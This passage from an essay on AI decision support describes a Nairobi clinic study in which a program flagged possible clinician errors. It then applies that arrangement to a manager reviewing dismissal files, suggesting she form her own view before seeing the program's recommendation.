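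A computer can also stay silent unless the person seems to be making a mistake. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried this with OpenAI in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians examined patients and recorded their decisions as usual, while a program read the notes and interrupted only if it found a possible problem. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to physicians who reviewed the records, clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better afterwards. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but this is the clearest case of a computer supporting a person's decisions in ordinary work.

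The Nairobi program reverses the usual arrangement, in which a computer proposes and a person checks. The clinicians had to examine every patient, so they kept practising their skills. They also had reason to take an interruption seriously, because the program did not comment on everything.

The manager with 600 files could work in the same way, but she would need more than 48 seconds a file. If she takes eight minutes to read a file and write down her own view before the program shows its recommendation, she can review 60 a day. The company would need ten reviewers to get through 600 files in a day, or would have to consider fewer people for dismissal. If it recorded her first view, the program's recommendation and the final decision, it could also investigate a sample of the cases where they differed and estimate how many errors she corrects and how many she introduces.
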